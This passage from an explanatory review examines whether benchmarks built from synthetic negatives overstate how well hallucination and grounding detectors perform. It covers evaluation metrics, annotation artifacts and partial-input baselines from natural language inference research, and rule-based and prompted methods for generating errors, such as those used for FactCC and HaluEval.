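# Do synthetic negatives make hallucination and grounding detectors look better than they are?

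## What grounding detectors do and how they are scored

People often use language models to answer questions from documents or to summarise them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches passages and the model writes its answer from them. In summarisation, the user supplies the document. In both settings, models sometimes write things that have no basis in the text they were given, which researchers call hallucinations. A grounding detector looks for hallucinations by judging whether a source (the document or passages the response should be based on) supports a response (an answer, a summary or a single claim).

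Developers choose between detectors by their scores on test sets. Many of those sets contain errors created on purpose, and it is unclear how well a score on them predicts a detector's ability to catch the mistakes that models make on their own.

### One source, three responses

Take this short source:

> The Harlow Street library opened in 1962. It closed for repairs in March 2021 and reopened fourteen months later.

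Here are three possible answers to the question of when the library reopened:

- The library reopened in May 2022.
- The library reopened in May 2021.
- The library reopened in May 2022 with a new children's room.

The source supports the plain "May 2022" answer, although the reader has to calculate the date. "May 2021" contradicts the source. The third answer gets the date right but adds a children's room, which may well exist but isn't mentioned in the source's two sentences.

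The usual names for the two kinds of error come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of one-sentence news summaries. An intrinsic error misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic error adds material from outside it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) draws the line slightly differently, using "intrinsic" for anything inconsistent with the source and "extrinsic" for anything a reader cannot verify from it. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses with human labels, calls the two kinds "conflict" and "baseless information". Some conflicts are slight. In one, the passage recommended weeks 20 to 32 for a 3D ultrasound and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures, but the model's response gave weeks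 20 to 32 for the best pictures.

Additions seem to be more common than conflicts. Maynez and colleagues found extrinsic errors in 63% to 72% of the summaries from each of four systems, and intrinsic errors in 17% to 20%. In RAGTruth, baseless information also outnumbered conflicts, especially in question answering. This matters for anyone who creates errors by swapping one name or number for another, because such a swap usually produces a conflict.

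### Entailment

The task is related to an older one in language research, recognizing textual entailment. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini defined it in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) as deciding whether people would typically infer the meaning of a hypothesis (H) from the meaning of a text. In the wording that became standard, used for example in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a human reader "would infer that H is most likely true". This is looser than logical entailment, which requires the hypothesis to hold in every situation where the text holds. For example, one text in the 2005 set described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as true, even though he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994.

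Researchers also call this task natural language inference, and most of its datasets now have three labels. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, gives the example text "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". This text entails the claim that a woman is on the phone and contradicts the claim that a woman is sleeping. The claim that she is walking her dog is neutral, because the text neither entails nor contradicts it.

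Grounding is close to entailment, with the source as the text and the response as the hypothesis. *MiniCheck* (2024) defines the detector as a function M(D, c) that returns 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 otherwise, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as unsupported. If there are several documents, only one needs to support the claim. There is some evidence for the analogy. Maynez and colleagues compared automatic measures with human judgements of faithfulness to the article, and found a rank correlation of 0.43 for an entailment classifier, against 0.16 to 0.20 for measures of word overlap.

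Entailment is an imperfect match for grounding, though. Entailment datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, while a source may run to many pages. A single sentence of a response may also contain four separate facts, and the whole sentence fails if any one of them is unsupported. Annotators don't share one rule on how much inference to allow, either. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, note that the treatment of inferences and world knowledge depends on each dataset's annotators, though they add that the models of the time rarely produced such tricky cases.

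### Support is different from truth

A response can be true but unsupported by its source. Poliak's survey includes a pair whose text describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany and whose hypothesis is that he is a Wimbledon champion. The hypothesis is true, but the text does not entail it. In the sample that Maynez and colleagues studied, 77% of the BBC's own summary sentences contained something that the rest of the article did not support, often because the journalist knew more than the article contained.

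Whether a detector should flag such statements is a choice. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions in a summary. Niu and colleagues labelled them as hallucinations because models often get such details wrong. One example is a model's unsupported claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also tagged these passages separately so that users with a different policy can count them differently.

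A response that faithfully repeats a false or irrelevant source counts as grounded under the usual definition in computer science. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, instead calls such a response "misgrounded", because an answer that rests on case law from the wrong jurisdiction is no use to a lawyer. Many papers use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world. A grounding detector has to judge only faithfulness. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) developed guidelines for human annotators who make the same judgement.

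### Kinds of detector

Trained entailment classifiers are fairly small models that developers fine-tune on labelled pairs of source and response. The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and was fine-tuned on 35,000 pairs, 14,000 of them synthetic. A response passes if the model scores it above 0.5. These classifiers are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. Checking 13,000 test examples cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

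An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether the source supports the response. It needs no training data, but its quality depends on the model and the prompt.

Consistency checks compare several samples from the same model. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) assumes that a model will repeat a learned fact across samples, while invented details will vary and may contradict each other. The method needs no source, so it measures how consistent the model is, and it will miss an unsupported claim that the model repeats every time.

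A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Earlier probes needed the activations of the model that wrote the response, so they could not check responses from models behind a closed interface. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead have a separate model read the source, the question and the finished response in one pass. They average the activations of a middle layer over the words of the response, and a logistic regression turns the average into a probability that the response is unsupported.

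### Why test builders make errors on purpose

Testing any of these detectors requires unsupported responses with reliable labels. The obvious way to get them is to collect what models write while trying to do their task and have people mark the errors, which are called natural errors. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to annotate.

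How often natural errors occur depends a good deal on the model and the task. On RAGTruth's questions, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the share of responses with an error ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Errors were far more common when the task was to describe a business from structured data, appearing in 69% of responses across the six models. Among a dozen models on the leaderboard in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), rates ranged from about 6% to 21%. At a rate of 5%, a builder who wants 500 natural errors has to label about 10,000 responses.

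Labels are also slow to produce and open to dispute. Niu and colleagues paid annotators with relevant degrees $25 an hour and had two of them label every response. They agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of marked passages, and cases where they differed considerably went to a third review. Chen and colleagues worked with sources of up to 94,000 characters. Their individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time after two rounds of training, so the team collected up to six judgements per item.

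Synthetic negatives avoid most of this expense. The builder edits a correct response or tells a language model to write an incorrect one, and so knows the label from the start and often exactly where the error is. The builder can also make as many negatives as needed, in any proportion.

Testing a detector on supported responses mixed with synthetic negatives, and reporting only that score, assumes that it predicts how the same detector would score, on the same metric and type of source, if the negatives were natural errors. The prediction can fail because the procedure for making negatives leaves an artifact, a feature that reveals the label regardless of what the source contains, and the detector has learned to use it. It can also fail without any artifact, if synthetic errors are more obvious than natural ones or of different kinds. Niu and colleagues warned that synthetic and natural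 errors can differ substantially. In 2005, the PASCAL organisers wrote that results on their own test set, for which annotators had picked the examples and split them evenly between the two labels, do not directly predict performance in a particular application.

### The metrics

Suppose a test set holds 500 unsupported and 500 supported responses, and a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
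|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Supported | 50 | 450 | 500 |

- Recall is the share of unsupported responses that the detector flags: 400/500 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the share of supported responses that it flags by mistake: 50/500 = 0.10.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 400/450 = 0.89.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.84.
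- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on unsupported responses (0.80) and on supported ones (0.90), so 0.85. Chance is 0.50.

These definitions treat "unsupported" as the class to find. Some papers use "supported" instead. Balanced accuracy is the same either way, but precision, recall and F1 change.

Unlike every figure in the list, AUROC does not depend on where the developer sets the threshold for a flag. It is the probability that the detector gives a random unsupported response a higher suspicion score than a random supported one, with ties counting half. If two unsupported responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and three supported ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsupported response scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. If the detector in the table returns only "flag" or "pass", its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, 0.85.

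AUROC needs no threshold, so it can compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. On the 2,700 test responses of RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.663 for a MiniCheck model, 0.661 for a small LLM judge and 0.879 for a probe on that same LLM. These results don't show which kind of detector is best, because the probe was trained on 15,090 other responses from the same dataset, labelled under the same rules, while the judge had a single untuned prompt.

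AUROC can also overstate a detector's performance when a test set mixes groups with different error rates. The best probe in that study reached 0.894 on all six models' responses together, but averaged only 0.857 when each model's responses were scored separately. Mistral-7B made errors in 55.8% of its responses and GPT-4 in 9.3%, so a detector can get a higher combined score just by rating Mistral's responses as more suspicious than GPT-4's, regardless of what the source contains.

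### Prevalence and F1

Prevalence is the share of responses in a set that are unsupported. Test builders often fix it at 50%, and in use it may be far lower. Recall and the false positive rate are each computed within one class, so a change in the mix alone leaves them where they were. Precision combines the two classes, and F1 inherits the problem. With prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f,

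F1 = 2pr / (p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f).

Here is the same detector, with recall still 0.80 and the false positive rate still 0.10, on sets of 1,000 responses:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

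When prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, F1 halves even though the detector has not changed. The drop matters to whoever reads the flags, because at 5% most of them are false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the errors have become harder to detect. The baseline falls too, since a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 at 50% prevalence and 0.10 at 5%.

Published results show the effect, sometimes mixed with others. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the whole RAGTruth test set, where prevalence is 34.9%, but only about 0.40 on responses from the two models with error rates near 10%. Its AUROC was also lower on those two models, at 0.81 and 0.82, so prevalence cannot explain the whole drop in F1.

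Lower prevalence can explain a drop in F1 from synthetic to natural errors. Chen and colleagues ran one LLM judge on HaluEval, where a language model was instructed to write the wrong answers, and on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where the errors are natural. F1 fell from 0.825 to 0.617, while recall barely changed, from 0.872 to 0.856. Prevalence, the share of answers that contain errors, is 50% in HaluEval. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that it is about 18% in the RAGTruth test set, and that the judge's false positive rate was about 0.21 there and 0.24 on HaluEval. Balanced accuracy was therefore slightly higher on the natural errors, at roughly 0.825 against 0.815. At 18% prevalence, the judge's HaluEval error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.59, slightly below the 0.617 it achieved on RAGTruth.

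## What research on natural language inference found about shortcuts

A reader can correct for prevalence with a little arithmetic, but artifacts are harder to deal with because a test score doesn't show whether they are present. In 2018, three groups of natural language inference researchers found that a classifier could often guess the label of a pair from the hypothesis alone, without the premise, which is the text that should decide the label. Such a classifier has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the test set because of how people made the examples but fails elsewhere.

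### Hypotheses written to order

The best-known dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are photo captions from Flickr. For each caption, crowd workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, and these became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples. A successor, MultiNLI, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres.

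People who write many sentences for a dataset develop habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes several. To write a true sentence, workers made the photo's caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". To write one that might be true, they added a reason, a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". To write a false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the picture were asleep, which rules out most activities. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

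Some of the cues came from the instructions. The sample caption had two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers said that there were animals outdoors, that some puppies were running to catch a stick, and that the pets were sitting on a couch. "Animal", "outdoors" and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" all became cues in the finished dataset. Length was also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

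These shortcuts exist only as patterns across the dataset. They don't make any individual example wrong, so a person who checks examples one at a time won't find them.

### Guessing without the premise

To measure how well these cues predicted the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

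Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural classifier on ten datasets. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of them and did no better on the other four.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
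| MultiNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from existing annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation, then human labels | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Automatic word replacement | 61.1% | 57.5% |

The gains were largest in datasets where people were asked to write the hypotheses, but two of the other datasets are also relevant to grounding. One of them, FN+, contains non-entailed examples made by replacing a word with a wrong paraphrase, which turned "That is the way the system works" into "That is the road the system works". Many of these examples were ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues read 200 hypotheses and found that, among those the classifier had labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, against 20% of the non-entailed ones, so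 the classifier had apparently learned to detect bad grammar.

SPR is different because a classifier can answer some of its examples from knowledge about the world. One template states that someone or something was sentient, and a classifier can accept this for experts and reject it for a campaign without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues treated this as a separate kind of bias. A high score without the premise can come from either kind, and telling which requires looking at the examples.

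Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The accuracy of the best of three full models fell from 93.4% on easy SNLI examples to 72.7% on hard ones, and from 87.6% to 64.1% on MultiNLI. These numbers alone seem too weak to support their conclusion that such models rely heavily on artifacts. A model that used only the same cues as fastText would have got nearly all the hard examples wrong, so a full model that got 72.7% of them right must also have relied substantially on the premise.

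### Claims without evidence

FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, is closer to grounding. Each claim comes with evidence from Wikipedia and is labeled according to whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or is insufficient. Annotators made the false claims by altering existing ones, much as a builder of synthetic negatives does.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims without any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the most common label, and was only about eight points behind a leading system that used the evidence. Negative phrasing often predicted the label. In the training set, 83% of claims containing "did not" and 90% of those containing "yet to" were labelled "refutes". World knowledge seemed to matter less. A simpler claim-only classifier scored 57.3% with pretrained word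 representations and 54.1% with random ones, which hold no prior knowledge.

To test full models, the team built sets of four claim-evidence pairs in which the claim alone did not reveal the label. One original claim said that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the original evidence refuted it by placing him in a Los Angeles street gang. They then wrote a second claim, that he moved from Cuba to California at 15, and second evidence, that he was born in Havana and never left. The original evidence supports the second claim, while the second evidence supports the original claim and refutes the second. Each claim therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted, so any rule based on the claim alone gets exactly half the pairs right.

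Three models trained on FEVER scored between 80.8% and 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted pairs, but only between 55.9% and 58.7% on the new pairs, where chance is 50%.

The cues in the claims may not explain all of that drop. The new evidence is deliberately false about the real world (one item describes Telemundo, a Spanish-language network, as English-language), so a model's background knowledge could also mislead it. The selection of the original pairs may have contributed too, because they were all pairs that one of the three models had got right. Reweighting the training data so that the give-away phrases hardly predicted the label raised BERT's score only from 58.3% to 61.6%.

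A claim alone can carry information about its label even when it wasn't written for a dataset. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports this for two datasets of naturally occurring claims, though it describes FEVER's bias as more problematic.

### Shortcuts that need both texts

Some shortcuts use the premise badly, for example by treating word overlap as entailment. A model could do well on MultiNLI this way, because 2,158 of the training hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise were entailed and only 261 were not. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to find out whether models did this.

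HANS has 30,000 examples from 30 sentence templates. The hypothesis always reuses the words of the premise, but it follows from the premise in only half of the examples. The templates cover three versions of the shortcut. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS after training on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%. Random guessing would score 50% in each cell.

| Assumption tested | Example where it fails | Entailed | Not entailed |
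|---|---|---|---|
| A premise entails anything made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| A premise entails any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

Three other models scored between 1% and 11% on the non-entailed examples. Crowd workers found HANS fairly hard, scoring 76%, but they were about equally accurate on both labels. Nearly all of the models' errors came from labeling non-entailed examples as entailed, which is much better evidence of a shortcut than a low score alone.

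McCoy and colleagues thought the training data was the main cause of the problem. After they added 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates, BERT got essentially all of HANS right, but it didn't always generalise to templates they had held back. In one case it had apparently learned to reject every hypothesis whose premise was in the passive voice.

Small fine-tuned models still behave this way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap cases in HANS. Its new method for removing shortcuts raised the score on those cases to 54.3%, though results varied widely between training runs.

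### Competency problems and a test for single words

These studies found cues case by case, without a general rule for when a correlation counts as an artifact. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict rule. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. Meaning comes from how words combine, so on this view any word that predicts the label by itself is an artifact.

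They also modelled how human habits break the condition. Suppose a writer starts from unbiased examples but throws away a proportion r of those that combine a certain word with the label "supported". Half the examples with that word are unsupported, and the writer keeps all of them. The other half are supported, and the writer keeps a fraction 1 − r. Among the examples left, the unsupported share is

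0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 the share is 0.5, and with r = 0.75 it is 0.8. The formula doesn't depend on dataset size, so collecting more examples the same way doesn't change the bias.

A z-test shows whether an observed share is too far from the expected one to be luck:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of responses that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them that are unsupported, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information. Suppose half the responses in a test set are unsupported, and a word occurs in 100 responses, 80 of them unsupported. The denominator is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, so z = 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. If only 20% of the responses in the test set were unsupported, p₀ would be 0.2.

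Testing thousands of words produces some high z values by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI and raised the threshold to a z of about 5 to allow for this. A word that appears in 10 responses, 8 of them unsupported, has a z of only 1.9. But if 5,300 of 10,000 responses containing a word are unsupported, its z is 6, the same as in the example. A high z therefore means that a cue almost certainly exists, but the cue may be weak. If the word in the example came from a balanced set of 1,000 responses, flagging only the responses that contain it would give an accuracy of 56%.

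In SNLI, many of the highest z values belonged to common words that were only slightly skewed toward one label, such as "for" and "to" in neutral hypotheses. Slight skews seemed to affect models too. Gardner and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI with one word at a time. The probability it gave a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledged that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

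The definition is also stricter than some purposes require. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, and a system that only has to sort reviews may as well use it. Likewise, if models make more mistakes in responses that contain numbers, a detector that flags such responses more often will catch more natural errors, though it won't be checking whether the source supports them. A cue that comes only from the recipe for making synthetic negatives has no such use, because natural errors don't contain it.

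### What a partial-input baseline proves

Classifiers that receive only part of each example, like the hypothesis-only and claim-only ones above, are called partial-input baselines. They became a routine check on new datasets, and researchers then disagreed about what the results mean.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, argued that a low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. They built a version of SNLI in which each premise contained the code word A, C or E and each hypothesis contained B, D or F. A with B meant entailment, A with D neutral and A with F contradiction. The other six combinations followed the same scheme, so that every code word occurred equally often with every label. Neither code word predicts the label by itself, but a model that receives both can get every label right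 without understanding the sentences.

They found something similar in the real data. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had been getting wrong. If the noun is "camera", for instance, a hypothesis that a boy is crying is probably false, because people in such captions tend to be smiling at the camera. Another case looks more like ordinary inference than an artifact, since the noun was "train", from "toy train", and the hypothesis was that a boy was playing with toys. Word overlap is a clearer example of a shortcut that no hypothesis-only baseline can find.

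*SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, still draws the conclusion that Feng and colleagues warned against. It reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and takes them as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But the scores came from two general-purpose language models, which could not have learned the dataset's cues unless they were first trained on its hypotheses.

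Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) raised the opposite objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They argued that a model trained on full examples may learn to use the premise even though the hypothesis alone would often be enough. They took examples that a simple baseline had got right and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis alone. In one example, the hypothesis has a girl riding her ox in a desert, and the edit changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and get nearly all of the edited examples wrong.

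RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, averaged about 73% on the 300 edited SNLI examples. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. On 300 examples from a related two-label task, it scored about 75%. So the model did use the premise, though less reliably than its 91% on the ordinary test set suggests.

Whether models ignore the premise seems to depend on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with one from a random other example, which should turn nearly every verdict of entailment or contradiction into "neutral". Models trained on MultiNLI changed their verdict in only 47% to 82% of cases, compared with 97% to 100% for models trained on data from the older textual entailment challenges.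 In reading comprehension, baselines that saw only part of the input did very well, but full models still changed over 95% of their answers. A strong baseline therefore did not reliably indicate that full models took the shortcut. The swap also would not catch a model that relies on word overlap, which would pass easily.

In that study, a model called T5-large scored 89.3% on MultiNLI and changed its verdict in 71.5% of the swaps. After training with some swapped premises added, it changed its verdict in 99.7% of them, but its MultiNLI score was still 89.3%, so the ordinary test did not show the difference between the two models.

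The two objections are compatible, and the current interpretation includes both. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists but does not show that models use it.

### Inference data written by language models

Language models now do much of the writing that crowd workers used to do. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written versions, compared with 72% on the human-written SNLI.

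Model-written hypotheses were far more repetitive than human-written ones. "Swimming in a pool" occurs over 10,000 times in the training hypotheses GPT-4 wrote, usually as a contradiction. A simple classifier with only ten words as features scored above 60% on every model-written set, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. The model-written hypotheses also shared some patterns with the crowd workers', since a classifier trained on human SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its score on SNLI.

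Bad labels don't explain this. In a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. A builder who checked only label accuracy would have preferred GPT-4's data. However, the study used older models with a single prompt and didn't filter their output.

Changing a generator's instructions can greatly reduce shortcuts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested new hypotheses that generators wrote for Wikipedia sentences in two styles, one like MultiNLI's and one meant to be free of cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the first style and 41.9% on the second, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI. Negation words appeared in 39% of contradictions in the first style and in none in the second. A classifier trained on MultiNLI can detect only cues present in MultiNLI, so the 41.9% score doesn't rule out new ones.

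### What carries over to grounding tests

Gardner and colleagues point out that when many people write examples, their personal habits partly cancel out, and only the shared ones remain. One generator with one prompt is in effect a single writer, so its habits don't cancel out, and the synthetic negatives it produces are more regular than examples written by a crowd.

SNLI's workers wrote all three kinds of hypothesis, but in a grounding test the supported responses often come from people or from a model's ordinary output, and only the unsupported ones go through the recipe. Any difference in style between the two could then predict the label. Editing supported responses keeps the styles closer but can still leave cues. Under simplifying assumptions, Gardner and colleagues showed that edits remove single-word cues only if they change the label about half the time. Edits to a set of yes/no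 questions came close to this and left few detectable cues, while edits to film reviews changed the label every time and left the cues about as common as before. A recipe that only turns supported responses into unsupported ones also changes the label every time, so it could leave cues too.

The analogy is weaker for detectors that were never trained on the recipe's synthetic negatives. Nearly all the models above learned from training examples with the same artifacts as the test, and so would a classifier or probe trained on synthetic negatives. An LLM judge with no examples in its prompt has not learned from such data, although it could share general associations, such as between negation and falsehood. Adding examples to the prompt may bring the problem back. When Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 three sets of MultiNLI examples, its accuracy rose, but the share of swapped premises that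 changed its verdict fell from 93% to 62%.

The other big difference is source length. A long source may contain most of a response's words whether or not it supports them, so simple word overlap is less informative for swapped names and dates. But an invented detail often adds words that aren't in the source, and a detector that flags those words will often be right. Long sources also leave more room for artifacts in the source text, for instance from how a dataset builder chooses or cuts passages. A baseline that receives only the response would miss these artifacts. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), which examines how fact-checking datasets construct their "not enough information" cases, notes that earlier work looked mostly at the claim.

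## How synthetic negatives are made and what traces they leave

Most synthetic negatives are made in one of three ways. A program edits a correct sentence by fixed rules, a language model writes a wrong answer on request, or a language model changes a correct answer as little as possible. Each method leaves traces in the response, some of which a detector can use to predict the label without the source.

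### Editing by rule

The best-known set of rules produced the training data for FactCC, a detector of errors in news summaries. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, first studied what summarisation models got wrong, which was mostly names, numbers and pronouns. They then wrote a program that puts similar errors into sentences from news articles:

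1. Pick a random sentence from an article. Because it comes from the article, it counts as supported.
2. Paraphrase it by machine-translating it into another language and back. The paraphrase also counts as supported.
3. Apply the error rules to the sentence and to its paraphrase. The results count as unsupported.
4. Add noise to all the examples by repeating or deleting random words.

| Edit | Before | After | Possible trace |
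|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux | A place or club where a person belongs |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien | An implausible amount |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife | A pronoun that clashes with the rest of the text |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted | "Not" or "n't" |
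| Noise | Snow was predicted | Snow was was predicted | None, because both classes have it |

The program treated people, places and institutions as one group and swapped freely within it, so Bordeaux, a French city and football club, became Charlton's coach. It also put dates and other numbers in a single group, so a year could replace a sum of money. Readers can tell that something is wrong with such a sentence without seeing the article. The pronoun rule swapped only words of the same grammatical kind, so "your" could replace "his", but news reports rarely address the reader like that.

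The negation rule adds "not" to some sentences and removes it from others. But news sentences are mostly affirmative, so the program probably added "not" much more often than it removed it. The word would then predict the unsupported label, much as "did not" predicted "refutes" in FEVER.

Natural errors contain some of these cues too. One summarisation model confused the singer B.B. King with a publicist, Angela Moore, and wrote that Moore was at home with "his grandchildren". A detector that had learned to flag mismatched pronouns would catch this error.

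Apart from the noise, a synthetic negative made from an unparaphrased sentence is a copy of that sentence with one edit, so a detector can find the closest sentence in the article and flag whatever differs. This uses the source, so a baseline that sees only the response would miss the trace. Comparing sentences works well for swapped names, but many natural errors have no near-copy in the article. In one such error, the model merged a woman in police custody with her disabled son and wrote "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler". Both halves of that phrase are in the article, but Nyia Parler is the mother.

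Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, applied similar swaps to news articles' reference summaries, which are not simply copies of source sentences. They swapped names only for names of the same type. In one example, an article reported that 100 people on a cruise ship had fallen ill, 95 of them passengers, and the swap changed the number in "100 passengers and crew members" to 95. Because 95 occurs in the article, a detector that only checks whether each number appears somewhere in the source would miss the error.

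Kryściński and colleagues made about a million synthetic examples, half of them unsupported, but used them only to train FactCC. They tested it on 503 sentences written by summarisation models, and labelled those sentences themselves. Artifacts in the synthetic data therefore could not have inflated FactCC's published score, though they could have made the detector worse.

### Asking for a wrong answer

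In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write the errors. The dataset contains 30,000 synthetic negatives, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. It also includes a separate set of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled.

For question answering, the team took a question, its correct answer and a supporting passage from HotpotQA, an older dataset based on Wikipedia. They gave ChatGPT all three and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt described four ways of going wrong, with examples:

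- contradicting the passage or inventing something that isn't in it
- misunderstanding the question
- being too general or too specific
- drawing a conclusion that the passage doesn't allow

ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each question, one from a single long prompt and one after receiving the instructions in stages. It then chose one of them for the dataset. The researchers call this procedure sampling-then-filtering.

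Some of the wrong answers show little trace of how they were made. ChatGPT replaced "Conservative" with "Labour Party" when asked for the party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. Others differ noticeably from a normal HotpotQA answer, which is usually a short phrase. One question asks which city two skyscrapers are in, and the answer could be just "New York City", but ChatGPT wrote a 13-word sentence that repeats both addresses and places them in Albany. The prompt limited the wrong answer to about five more words than the right one, which still left room for a consistent difference in length.

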